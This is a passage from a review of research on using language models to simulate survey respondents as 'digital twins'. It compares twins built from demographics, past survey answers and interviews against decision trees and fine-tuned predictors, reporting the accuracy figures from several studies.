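One can also estimate Austria's average answer without a language model by averaging the answers from neighboring countries. Wang tried this, and it ranked the countries about as well as the best backstory, with a median correlation of 0.55. It estimated the average answers themselves much more accurately, with a typical error of 5.6% of the scale's length, compared with 18.0% for the model with full backstories. It was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Also accounting for national income raised the correlation to 0.62.

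Unlike the model, this comparison needs survey data from the neighbors, but anyone able to check whether a simulation works in Europe already has such data.

### Party and ideology do most of the work

Removing parts of the backstory shows which attributes matter. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) did this with GPT-4.1-mini and ten questions from the 2020 ANES, on topics such as gun regulation, refugees and health insurance. The full profile had eight attributes: race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance, political interest and how often the person discusses politics.

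They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the simulated distribution of answers was from the human one. It compares each distribution with their average, and is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. If people split evenly between two options and the simulated sample splits 80 to 20, the divergence is 0.07. If everyone in the simulated sample picks the same option, it is 0.31.

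| Profile in the prompt | Average divergence from human answers |
|---|---|
| All eight attributes | 0.090 |
| Without ideology | 0.098 |
| Without ideology or party | 0.186 |
| No profile | 0.265 |

Removing both ideology and party erased 55% of the improvement from the full profile. Removing ideology alone did little damage when party remained. Chapala and colleagues also tested each attribute separately, for example by checking whether simulated women resembled real women more than real men. Only ideology and party clearly passed, and the effects of the other six attributes were smaller by a factor of roughly ten or more.

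These results concern totals, and none of the profiles represented a real person. The researchers drew each attribute separately, so a profile could combine "strong Republican" with "extremely liberal". All ten questions are political, and party would presumably matter less for questions about health or loneliness.

Political information didn't improve Wang's country rankings, and adding it to a backstory that already named the country made them slightly worse. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Wang's backstories mentioned party affiliation without naming the party, whereas "strong Republican" is a strong clue to an American's likely views on guns. Knowing that one respondent leans left also doesn't help much in working out whether Finns trust the police more than Bulgarians do.

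The wording of the question can also affect the answers. All three models that Chapala and colleagues tested gave socially approved answers more often than people did, for example on racial diversity. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of asking the model directly, reduced this tendency in GPT-4.1-mini and in a small Llama model, but not in a larger one. Wang tried a similar change with Qwen and found no effect on individual prediction. The average within-country correlation was 0.027 for one wording and 0.029 for the other. A better prompt can make aggregate results more accurate without improving predictions of how individuals differ.

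### A person's own writing

People may reveal more when they aren't trying to summarize themselves. The Facebook study by Di Cursi and colleagues used text from 125 people, who had written an average of about 870 words each. GPT-4 and three small open models answered a 60-item questionnaire on their behalf.

Reading people's posts did not improve the small model Gemma's estimates of their openness. On the five-point scale, Gemma was off by an average of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4, which also read the posts, was off by 0.50. All three errors were smaller than the 0.68 from drawing a random score from the general population.

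A predictor can easily beat random draws without any information about the individual, by always guessing the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing a random person's score gives an average error about 41% larger than guessing the mean, because the random guess adds its own variation.

GPT-4's overall error of 0.50 came disproportionately from people with low true openness scores. Its error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. The median openness score in this dataset was 4.25, so GPT-4 would produce this pattern if it rated nearly everyone as quite open.

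The posts helped in some cases. With all the questions in one prompt, adding the posts reduced Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. But this mostly corrected Llama's very poor predictions without posts, and the error was still higher than Gemma's 0.57, also without posts. Longer excerpts didn't reliably help.

In another test, the researchers left out the posts and gave the models each person's true Big Five scores. The models should then have had little to do beyond converting the scores into questionnaire answers. GPT-4 did this well for extraversion and neuroticism but less consistently for the other traits, while the small models often answered near the middle of the scale even for people with extreme scores. Since the models had the true scores, these errors came from how they used the information, not from gaps in it. Newer models might well do better.

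Di Cursi and colleagues did not report correlations because correlations can look weak when scores cover a narrow range, even if the errors are small, but this is a reason to report both correlations and errors.

### When a demographic profile is enough

The main advantage of demographic profiles is their low cost. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for their entire word-list test. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or over $63,000 for the 1,052 people in their final sample. A researcher checking whether a question is confusing, or choosing which of twenty wordings to test properly, may reasonably start with demographic profiles.

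Models can also get rough comparisons between groups right on some topics. In US politics, a profile that includes party will usually put Democrats and Republicans on the correct sides of an issue. In Wang's study, the simulated rankings of countries by trust in the police, parliament and the legal system correlated at about 0.80 with the real rankings, but the rankings for several questions about health, income and safety were backwards. Wang suggests that models do better on topics people often write about in public. People have written a lot about which countries trust their institutions, but there is no well-known ranking of countries by how safe people feel walking home after dark.

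A model can match a country's average answers without predicting how individuals there will answer. Across Wang's 42 questions, the simulated averages followed the real ones more closely for Switzerland (0.91) than for Israel (0.75), but the correlation across individuals was 0.014 in Switzerland and 0.077 in Israel. Wang recommends the method only for exploratory rankings, on topics where it has already passed a check against real data, and only if no surveys from comparable countries are available.

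## Building a twin from past survey answers

Many people have already answered hundreds of survey questions for a national panel, a university or a market-research firm. If those answers make good twins, researchers can use them instead of conducting two-hour interviews. The results so far look contradictory. Park and colleagues built twins from people's other survey answers and reached 69.3% accuracy on the GSS, 8.9 points above demographic twins. Peng and colleagues built twins from about 500 past answers per person, tested them on 19 new studies, and gained only 0.2 points over demographic twins.

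### The Twin-2K-500 dataset

In early 2025, Toubia and colleagues surveyed Americans in four rounds on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. They started with 2,509 people whose mix of age, sex and ethnicity resembled the country's. Of these, 2,058 completed all four rounds, which took about two hours and 25 minutes in total and paid $37. The first three rounds contained 500 questions.

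| Kind of question | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | Income, party, religious attendance |
| Personality | 279 | Big Five, empathy, anxiety, need for uniqueness |
| Cognitive ability | 85 | Logic puzzles, numeracy, financial literacy |
| Economic preferences | 34 | Splitting money with a stranger, waiting for a larger reward |
| Experiments on judgment | 48 | Classic demonstrations of biases |
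| Purchases | 40 | Whether to buy a product at the price shown |

The target questions were the 88 questions in the experiments and purchases, which made up 17 tasks. Each twin received its person's answers to the other 412 questions. The fourth round repeated the target questions to measure how consistently people answered them.

Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, were 71.7% accurate, with partial credit for close answers on numerical questions. Dividing this by the retest agreement of 81.7% gives a normalized accuracy of about 88%. But random answers were already 59.2% accurate, so the twins closed only a little over half the gap between random answers and retest agreement. Toubia and colleagues did not test demographic twins, so this first result couldn't show whether the hundreds of psychological questions made the twins more accurate than demographics alone would have.

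The twins were less successful at reproducing the experiments' results. In ten experiments that showed different groups different versions of a question, the participants showed the effect known from earlier research, while the twins showed it in only six. In five experiments that gave everyone the same questions, the twins matched the human results in two. One of the failures concerned a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death, against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did.

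### Nineteen new studies with the same people

Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back. The team's 23 researchers designed 19 studies on topics they were curious about, including hiring algorithms, luxury goods, online privacy, political donors and creativity. They preregistered 164 outcomes, publicly committing to what they would measure before collecting the data. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people took part in at least one study, many of them in several.

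Each twin took the same study as its human counterpart, with the same version of every question. In one study, 1,003 people rated how likely they would be to share 16 entertaining headlines. Half were true, such as one about a man who asked a judge for a sword fight with his ex-wife, and half were false, such as one about a singing spider. Some people first had to think about accuracy, for example by judging whether another headline was true. Earlier research on political news had found that this makes people favor true headlines. Thinking about accuracy had no clear effect on the people in this study, but it made their twins favor true headlines, as the earlier research would predict.

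The main twins ran on GPT-4.1 and used each person's full record of about 128,000 characters. For comparison, the researchers tested demographic twins, the generic model and random answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (generic model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
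| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between twins built from the full record and twins built from demographics alone is small enough to be due to chance. The improvement in correlation is statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.197 is still low and explains about 4% of the variance in people's answers.

The generic model has no information about individuals, but its answers still correlate positively with theirs because people in the same study sometimes saw different versions of a question. If one version gets higher ratings from both people and the model, their answers correlate. Some of the full-record twins' correlation of 0.197 may also come from these differences between versions and not from information about individuals.

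Peng and colleagues also trained decision trees on the full records to find out how much those records could predict. Like the trees in the GSS study, these learned from other participants' answers to each target question. Even when the trees were trained on 650 people, the correlation between their predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation was about the same as that of trees trained on 180 people, so for ranking people, they were roughly as useful as running the actual study on 180 participants and predicting everyone else's answers from the results. On accuracy, the twins only matched trees trained on about 75 people.

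#### Where the twins did better or worse

Peng and colleagues labeled each outcome by topic and type and estimated how each label related to the correlation. Correlations were higher for outcomes about thinking and reasoning, interacting with technology, personality, conflict, and helping others. They were lower for political outcomes, judgments of whether something is good or bad, and outcomes where one answer would make the respondent look better than another.

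Correlations were also lower when the wording varied between participants. A model may infer more from such a change than the researcher intended, for example that a higher-priced product is better.

These patterns are tentative. The 164 outcomes come from 19 studies, so a result for one topic may reflect just a few studies, and only 12 of the outcomes were political.

#### Changing the model and its settings

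The simplest change, lowering the language model's temperature, helped most. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Reducing it from the default of 0.7 to 0 raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232 and accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752, at no extra cost. The gain in correlation was about two-thirds of the gain from using the full record instead of demographics. Random variation in the twins' answers weakens a correlation just as random variation in people's answers does.

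GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro did not do significantly better than GPT-4.1, and neither did a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. Replacing the full record with a summary a tenth as long made little difference.

### Twins from existing panels

Toubia and colleagues designed their questions for building twins. Most survey data comes from panels that question the same people year after year for other purposes. Three European studies from 2026 built twins from such panels.

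#### Germany

The twins in *Synthetic Personalities* represent 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984. The researchers kept 949 questions from the 2023 survey. They always gave the twins the 38 demographic items and randomly split the rest into 728 questions for building the twins and 183 target questions. The panel's license prohibited sending the data to commercial models, so they used three open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

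The results for Qwen 3, one of these models, show how accuracy changed as the twins received more answers. In this test, the model read the original questions and answers and replied without reasoning first.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (generic model) | about 65% | 0 |
| Demographics | 70.6% | 0.265 |
| Plus a quarter of the answers | 70.6% | 0.248 |
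| Plus half | 73.2% | 0.351 |
| Plus three quarters | 75.4% | 0.434 |
| Plus all 728 | 76.2% | 0.504 |

The first 182 answers did not improve predictions, and most of the improvement came from the next 364. Across all models and prompt designs, going from demographics to all the answers raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 points and correlation by 0.22. Among the models, Gemma 4 reached the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 the highest correlation, 0.590.

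These results look far better than those of Peng and colleagues, but the target questions were very different. Only about seven of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. Two-thirds were about migration, housing and household equipment, jobs, or income and taxes. The answers to such questions are closely related. For example, knowing that someone is retired and owns a house reveals a lot about their working hours and rent. The researchers removed near-duplicate questions, but these connections remain. A twin that infers such facts correctly is useful for filling gaps in a customer database, but its success is weaker evidence that it could predict a person's opinion of a new law.

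#### The Netherlands

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by having twins predict answers to later surveys than the ones they were built from. It used the Dutch LISS panel, which runs both recurring core surveys and one-off surveys on particular topics. In one test, twins of 500 people had only those people's answers to one-off surveys from before 2023 and had to predict their answers to the 2023 core surveys. In the other, the twins used answers to earlier core surveys to predict answers to one-off surveys.

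On the core surveys, the generic model (GPT-5.4) picked the person's exact answer 47.8% of the time. Adding 34 background variables raised this to 50.7%, and a written profile of the person's earlier answers raised it to 52.1%. Quoting the earlier answers most relevant to each group of target questions raised it to 53.1%. The best of the three models, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 53.6%.

The twins were better at matching the population. For GPT-5.4, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the twins' answers and people's fell from 0.530 without personal information to 0.306 with the richest prompt. The match was closest on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, and worst on social integration, leisure and personality.

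Jia and colleagues also found that twins did best on questions where people's answers varied little, and for people who answered in common ways. This strength is of limited use because predicting the most common answer for everyone also works best in those cases. The researchers then sorted people and twins separately into types by their answers. The two groupings had almost nothing in common for nearly every model and prompt.

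#### France, Germany and Spain

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of twins for people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. One kind was built from seven demographic facts, and the other from the same facts plus about 175 answers from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. The target questions covered how far ahead people think, how much financial risk they accept, and what they know about money.

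The demographic twins' answers clustered around the average. These twins also answered too many knowledge questions correctly and said "don't know" too rarely. Twins given the survey answers had the same problems to a lesser degree.

The researchers then tried to reproduce a published American study of retirement saving, using twins of people who had answered the 2004 GSS. In that study, people who thought further ahead, accepted more risk or knew more about retirement planning tended to save more, and the effect of each factor depended on the others. For example, knowledge might matter more for people who think further ahead. Both kinds of twins reproduced the separate effects, but only twins with survey answers showed significant combined effects. Some effects still had the wrong size or direction, so a researcher relying on the twins could have correctly concluded that the factors interact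 but been wrong about how.

### Why the studies disagree

How much past answers help seems to depend mostly on how closely they relate to the target questions. The table compares twins given only demographics with twins given past answers.

| Study | Past answers the twins had | Target questions | Accuracy with demographics | Accuracy with past answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Other survey answers, including the rest of the GSS | GSS questions | 60.4% | 69.3% |
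| *Synthetic Personalities* (Qwen 3) | 728 answers from one survey | 183 questions from the same survey | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| Jia and colleagues (GPT-5.4) | One-off surveys from earlier years | Core surveys | 50.7% | 53.1% |
| Peng and colleagues | About 500 answers | 19 new studies | 74.6% | 74.8% |

The accuracy levels are not comparable because the formulas differ, but the gains shrink from 8.9 points to 0.2 as the target questions get further from the information the twins were given. On the GSS, a twin predicting someone's confidence in Congress may already have that person's answer about confidence in the Supreme Court. Park and colleagues checked the GSS for duplicate questions and found none, so the twin isn't copying an answer, but this is still much easier than predicting how the same person would react to a hiring algorithm.

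The table can't settle this, because the studies also used different people and models. But within Park and colleagues' study, the survey answers that added nearly nine points on the GSS did not improve predictions for the same people in the economic games. Twins built from those answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins.

The decision trees provide further evidence, because they contain no language model. On the GSS, adding people's other survey answers to their demographics raised the trees' accuracy from 62.1% to 72.6%. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, giving trees the full record instead of demographics made them only marginally more accurate. If a method that learns directly from human answers gains little accuracy from the records, the main problem is probably that the records contain little information about the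 new outcomes.

There are exceptions in both directions. In Park and colleagues' study, survey answers improved predictions of Big Five traits even though the twins had no answers about the trait being predicted. In the new studies, the full record greatly raised the correlation for feeling a lack of control. Twin-2K-500 includes long questionnaires on anxiety, depression and how clear people's sense of self is, so the twins probably had more relevant information for this outcome than for most others.

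Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the GSS, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit, which makes improvements look smaller. But *Synthetic Personalities* also gives partial credit on rating scales and numbers, and it still found that past answers raised accuracy considerably. Partial credit also doesn't explain why the across-person correlation in the new studies was only 0.197. The demographic twins in those studies were a stronger baseline, since they had 14 attributes compared with five in the GSS study. But twins given the full record were only 1.4 points more accurate than even the generic model, which had no attributes.

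Unstable answers may also have lowered the correlation. Peng and colleagues don't compare the new outcomes with a retest. If people's answers were as unstable as in the economic games, where the retest correlation across people was 0.44, even a perfect twin would be expected to correlate at only about 0.66 (the square root of 0.44). That is still well above the observed 0.197, so noise of this size could explain some of the shortfall but not most of it.

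**The age of the model** looks like a minor factor, although nobody has tested it cleanly. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, much newer than GPT-4.1. But rich personal information had already helped on the GSS when they used the older GPT-4o, and it also helped the small models in *Synthetic Personalities*. Peng and colleagues found no improvement from models up to Gemini 3 Pro. Those models are all older than Opus 5.5, though, and the trees don't set a strict upper limit, because a better model might find connections that trees miss with 650 examples. The new studies' data are public, so running a current model on them would be an easy check.

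**The novelty of the tasks** is harder to separate from their distance from the twins' information. The models' training data probably included a lot about the GSS, while many of the new studies used material that could not have been in any model's training data. Peng and colleagues found signs that familiarity matters. Their twins tended to stick with a preselected option in a classic experiment on organ donation but not in a less familiar one on green energy, while the human participants did the reverse. That result concerns average effects, though. Familiarity also isn't necessary for a large gain, since trees gained even more than twins from past answers on the GSS without being trained on any research about it. A direct test would give twins newly written questions on topics that their past answers cover well, and well-known questions on topics that they don't.

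### Choosing and organizing the answers

The two simplest ways to present a person's past answers to the model are to supply the original questions and answers or a summary written by a language model. A summary takes less compute to process, but it can lose important details.

Replacing a person's full record with a summary lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 68.0% in the original Twin-2K-500 tests. But in the 19 new studies, a summary of about 13,000 characters did about as well as the full record. This may be partly because the full record added little in those studies, so shortening it could do little harm. The summary replaced the 44 Big Five ratings, for example, with a score for each trait and its rank among other people's scores.

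In *Synthetic Personalities*, twins that had all the answers were more accurate with the original text than with a summary for every model, by 0.3 to 9.8 points. But twins ranked people better with summaries in half of the six comparisons, and in all six when they had only a quarter of the answers. The original text therefore seems to help twins predict the right value, but a summary can be just as good for telling people apart. Having the models reason before answering mostly improved the correlation and left average accuracy about the same.

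#### Selecting relevant answers

If the prompt has room for only some of the answers, it seems sensible to choose questions that divide people. *Synthetic Personalities* measures this with normalized entropy:

entropy = −(sum over the options of share × log₂ share) / log₂(number of options)

The result is 1 if people split evenly among the options and 0 if everyone picks the same one. A yes/no question that 99% of people answer with yes scores 0.08. The researchers added answers in order of entropy, highest first, and compared this with adding them in random order. They found no significant difference at any stage. A question can divide people evenly and still be unrelated to the one the twin must answer.

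Selecting past answers by their relevance to the target question makes more sense, but simple ways of doing this improve predictions only slightly. Jia and colleagues searched each person's earlier answers for those that shared words with the target questions or were similar in meaning. With GPT-5.4, adding these answers to the person's written profile raised the rate of exact matches by about one percentage point.

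Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, got a larger improvement by letting a program work out which answers matter for one kind of question. They used the 40 purchase decisions from Twin-2K-500. The program went through these steps:

1. A language model read the purchase questions and suggested six traits that might affect people's decisions.
2. The program found each person's survey answers related to those traits.
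3. It predicted the decisions of 20 people about 20 products with and without each trait, and kept the two traits that improved accuracy: restraint in spending and a preference for distinctive brands.
4. It compared rules for using the two traits. The best one let each trait affect the prediction separately, and only for products where it was relevant.

The final twins used answers to seven survey questions and the rule. Deng and colleagues tested them on 30 other people and 20 other products. The small model GPT-5.4-nano was 62.3% accurate with this method, up from 57.3% with the full transcript. Its accuracy against the answers people gave when asked again rose from 55.8% to 62.6%. Larger models with the full transcript did not do significantly better than the small model with seven answers.

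The comparison tests more than the selection of answers, because the program learned from 400 real purchase decisions and the twins with the full transcript did not. Its rule may partly have corrected the twins' general tendency to buy too much or too little, which would raise accuracy without distinguishing better between people. The twins also remained far below the 85.0% retest agreement, and it is unknown whether the method would work as well for other kinds of questions.

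#### Sorting answers into profiles

The same three researchers tried a more general approach. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a language model turn each person's answers into three profiles:

- **Background:** who the person is, and what the person knows and believes.
- **Decision procedure:** how the person reasons and deals with uncertainty.
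- **Evaluation:** what the person values, including budget, tastes, and attitudes to risk and waiting.

In a test on 100 people from Twin-2K-500 and all 17 original tasks, the profiles improved accuracy over the full transcript by 1.27 points with GPT-5.4-nano and 1.19 points with the larger GPT-5.4-mini. They also did better than an unstructured description of the same length, by 1.05 and 0.57 points respectively, although the second difference could be due to chance. So the improvement didn't come just from shortening the text.

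Most of the gain in accuracy came from the evaluation profile. Adding it to the other two profiles improved accuracy by 1.44 points with the smaller model and 1.22 with the larger one. The decision-procedure profile, which described at length how someone thinks, made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Deleting the headings had no significant effect either, and the gain did not come from letting the model speculate more freely about the person. Ye and colleagues did not compare the evaluation profile with an equally long addition of another kind, so any further relevant information might have helped as much.

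The improvement was also concentrated in the purchase decisions, where knowing someone's budget and tastes helps. Purchases made up a third of the scored answers but were only one of the 17 tasks. When the researchers weighted every task equally, only the larger model's advantage over the full transcript remained significant.

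## Training a model on other people's answers

A prompted twin predicts an answer using only information about its own person and what the language model has already learned about people in general, without other people's answers to the target question. Supervised prediction uses a sample of other people who answered both the background questions and the target question. A program learns how their background answers relate to their target answers, then uses that relationship to predict the answer of someone whose target answer is missing.

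### A few numbers for each person

Suppose a town asks residents to rate their support for four proposals from 0 to 10. Their ratings depend on how much they like public spending and how attached they are to tradition. Each resident has a score for each of these two traits, with 0 as the average. Each proposal has an average rating and a weight for each trait, which is how much the rating changes when that trait's score goes up by 1.

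| Proposal | Average rating | Spending weight | Tradition weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New library | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| New bus line | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| New swimming pool | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Opening shops on Sundays | 5 | 0 | −2 |

predicted rating = average + (spending weight × person's spending number) + (tradition weight × person's tradition number)

The table is the shared function. It is the same for everyone, and researchers can estimate it from residents who rated all four proposals.

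Ana has rated only the library (9) and the bus line (6), which are 3 points and 1 point above their averages. The library rating alone gives a spending number of 3/2 = 1.5, and the bus rating alone gives 1. The value with the smallest total squared error across both ratings is (2 × 3 + 1 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 1.4. Ana's predicted rating for the swimming pool is then 4 + 2 × 1.4 = 6.8. Because two answers are little evidence, a model would usually move Ana's number partway toward 0.

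Neither rating contains anything about tradition, because both proposals have a tradition weight of 0. The best guess for Ana's tradition number is therefore 0, and the predicted rating for Sunday opening is the average, 5. Ben gave the same two ratings and gets the same prediction. But if Ana's tradition number is really 2 and Ben's is −2, their real ratings are 1 and 9. Surveying ten thousand more residents would make the weights more precise without helping to tell Ana and Ben apart. Asking each of them one question about tradition would help a lot. (If the two traits tended to go together in this town, the spending ratings would at least offer a weak clue.)

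Real predictors are more complicated, but most have these two parts. Decision trees use a person's raw answers instead of trait numbers, and their shared part is a long series of branching rules. With a prompted twin, the prompt contains the information about the person, and the language model has to rely on a rough version of the table learned from its training text.

### What training adds on the GSS

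Park and colleagues trained an open language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to predict participants' real answers from the same prompts they had used for their best twins, which contained the interview and the participant's other survey answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, here 117 million, or 0.43% of the model. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, splitting the participants into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until every group had been tested once.

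For comparison, they trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method in which each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. The trees used demographics and the person's other survey answers, but no interviews.

| Predictor | Trained on the target questions? | All 150 GSS questions | Ordered scales | Two options | Unordered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, interview and survey | No | 69.0% | 57.6% | 82.5% | 80.9% |
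| Claude Opus 5.5, interview and survey | No | 72.8% | 63.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Decision trees, survey and demographics | Yes | 72.6% | 62.2% | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen, interview and survey | Yes | 75.2% | 65.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% |
| The same people two weeks later | | 79.5% | 72.3% | 88.4% | 86.0% |

Training improved Qwen by 6.2 points, more than the 3.8 points that separated it from the much stronger Opus 5.5 before training. On the 18 questions with unordered options, the trained model predicted people's answers almost as well as asking them again. Most of the remaining gap is on questions with ordered scales.

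A model trained the same way but given only demographics in the prompt reached 62.2%, so other people's answers can't replace information about the person. Training also teaches the model which options are popular for each question, which a model that is only prompted has to guess, so some of the 6.2 points may have little to do with individuals.

On the Big Five, fine-tuning raised Qwen's within-person correlation from 0.71 to 0.84, close to the 0.86 that Opus 5.5 reached without fine-tuning. It also made the sample of twins more realistic in several ways, but did little to improve how well the twins captured differences between people in the economic games.

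### Why a classifier can match the best prompted twin

The trees contain no language model and used no interviews, yet they did about as well as the best prompted twins. The 0.2-point difference could easily be chance. With only survey answers, Opus 5.5 scored 69.3%, 3.3 points below the trees. The survey answers therefore contained more usable information than the prompted model extracted, and adding interviews closed the gap.

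But the trees needed a lot of data. Park and colleagues trained them on different numbers of people to see how accuracy changed.

| People whose answers to the target question the trees learned from | Accuracy | Points above or below the modal-answer baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.6% | −1.7 |
| 50 | 60.9% | +1.6 |
| 100 | 66.9% | +7.6 |
| 200 | 69.8% | +10.5 |
| 400 | 71.2% | +11.9 |
| 841 | 72.6% | +13.3 |

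The trees needed answers from about 200 people to match twins given only an interview (69.4%), and from all 841 to match twins given both an interview and survey answers.

In the 19 new studies by Peng and colleagues, the equivalent numbers for full-record twins were about 180 people for correlation and 75 for accuracy. Demographic trees needed answers from about 225 people to match the correlation of demographic twins. So the number of human answers that a prompted twin can replace varies widely with the measure and with the information the twin is given about the person.

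The most important advantage of a prompted twin over the trees is that it can answer a question nobody has answered yet. Park and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each of the 150 questions, and none of them could predict answers to a new one. A product team that wants reactions to a new slogan has no earlier answers to train on, and by the time it has collected several hundred, it knows most of what it wanted to know.

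Prompted twins can also use interview transcripts directly. Park and colleagues converted each transcript into 128 numbers summarizing its meaning and trained trees on them. These trees reached 61.6%, slightly below trees trained on just five demographic attributes (62.1%), while Opus 5.5 reached 69.4% from the same transcripts. A list of 128 numbers is a crude summary of a two-hour interview. The trees might do better if a language model first extracted specific facts, such as whether the person goes to church, but this approach would still need a language model to interpret the transcripts.

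### Learning each person's numbers

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, built a predictor much like the town example, but with 50 numbers per person instead of two. It uses 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 GSS questions from 1972 to 2021, with each answer reduced to one of two sides, such as agree or disagree. Each person's numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to fit that person's answers. The survey year also gets 50 numbers, and a small language model (Alpaca-7B) converts the question's wording into another 50. A network combines all three sets into a probability that the person agrees.

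The predictor can predict answers to a question that nobody in the data has answered, because the question's numbers come from its wording. Kim and Lee tested this and two easier tasks. Their main score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen "agree" answer has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen "disagree" answer, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the researchers removed from the training data | AUC | Predicted percentages within 5 points of the real ones |
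|---|---|---|
| Scattered individual answers | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| Everyone's answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| Every answer to a question | 0.701 | 17.5% |

The language model was hardly necessary for predicting scattered missing answers. Matrix factorization, which learns numbers for each person and question without using the question's wording, scored 0.856 on these and 0.807 when a whole year was missing.

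The AUC pools all the questions, so a predictor can score well by predicting agreement with the statements most people agree with. When Kim and Lee shuffled the learned numbers among respondents, so that each person had someone else's, the AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.720. An AUC of 0.701 on unseen questions is therefore weak evidence that the predictor can distinguish between people on those questions.

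They also compared it with GPT-4o, prompted with a person's demographics and the ten answers most correlated with the target question. GPT-4o predicted the right side 70.3% of the time. The trained predictor did better on scattered missing answers (78.7%) and on missing years (72.3%), but worse on unseen questions (67.2%). GPT-4o is now old, and a current model given more than ten answers would probably do better. But if nobody had answered a question yet, there would be no way to find the ten answers most correlated with it.

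The numbers that represent each person seem to capture broad outlooks, since removing the 50 questions most correlated with the target lowered the AUC only slightly. Learning those outlooks takes a fair number of answers. The AUC was 0.83 with 50 questions and leveled off at 0.88 with about 200. Demographics made no significant difference once the predictor had people's answers, ideology and party.

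All three of Kim and Lee's tests used people whose other answers were in the training data. To represent a new person, the model needs a set of numbers fitted to that person's answers, so they must answer some questions first.

#### When the person is new

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) directly tested predictions for newcomers, people whose ratings were not in the training data. The data came from 2,614 Americans who had judged how offensive, polite, intimate or positive a text was, or whether a chatbot conversation was safe. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3 8B, to predict one person's rating of one text. They gave the model either the text alone or the text with the person's attributes (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

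Most raters had judged dozens of texts, so during training the model could learn how the rater with a given ID, such as 72, tends to judge. The ID is arbitrary, but after training it works much like the 50 numbers in the GSS predictor.

When the texts were new but the raters were in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little and rater IDs improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID alone. For raters outside the training data, neither gave a meaningful improvement over the text alone. IDs couldn't have helped with these raters, but demographics could have. If the model had learned how older women tend to rate insults, its predictions should have improved for older women outside the training data too.

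Orlikowski and colleagues found the explanation by comparing familiar raters who had a unique combination of attributes with those who had a common one. Demographics helped mainly with the unique combinations. If only one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree, those attributes identify her just as an ID would, and the model can use them to recall her ratings. Testing this model only on familiar raters would therefore give the false impression that it had learned how groups differ. The five-fold test on the GSS avoids this mistake because the model never trains on the people it is tested on.

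The result covers four attributes, which don't include political leaning, and mostly one small model. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study of text ratings that found the reverse, with demographics improving predictions and IDs making them worse. They suggest that the datasets or the model designs may explain the difference.

### Learning to describe a person in words

A written description can do the same job as a list of numbers, and it has the advantage that a model can write one for somebody new. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, trained a small model to write descriptions of people from their conversations with chatbots. Training works like this:

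1. The model reads a conversation and describes what the user wanted and how the user behaves.
2. Another model plays the user from that description in a new conversation.
3. A judge, also a language model, compares the two conversations and lists what the description got wrong or left out.
4. The first model rewrites the description, and training teaches it to produce the better version on the first try.

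After training, the model wrote more concrete descriptions. For example, it might write that a user adds requirements one at a time rather than call the user "goal-oriented". When the researchers used the descriptions to recreate the original conversations, the judge's average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.95 out of 10. Descriptions by GPT-5.5, a far larger model without this training, scored 3.90.

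In that test, the model recreates a conversation it has just read. In a harder test, Mehri and colleagues took 147 people who weren't in the training data, described each person's behavior from one conversation, and used the description to simulate the same person doing a different task. This worked only modestly better than using a random stranger's description. The larger gain came from having any description at all, even a stranger's, because it kept the simulator from talking like a chatbot and so made the simulated users more like people in general.

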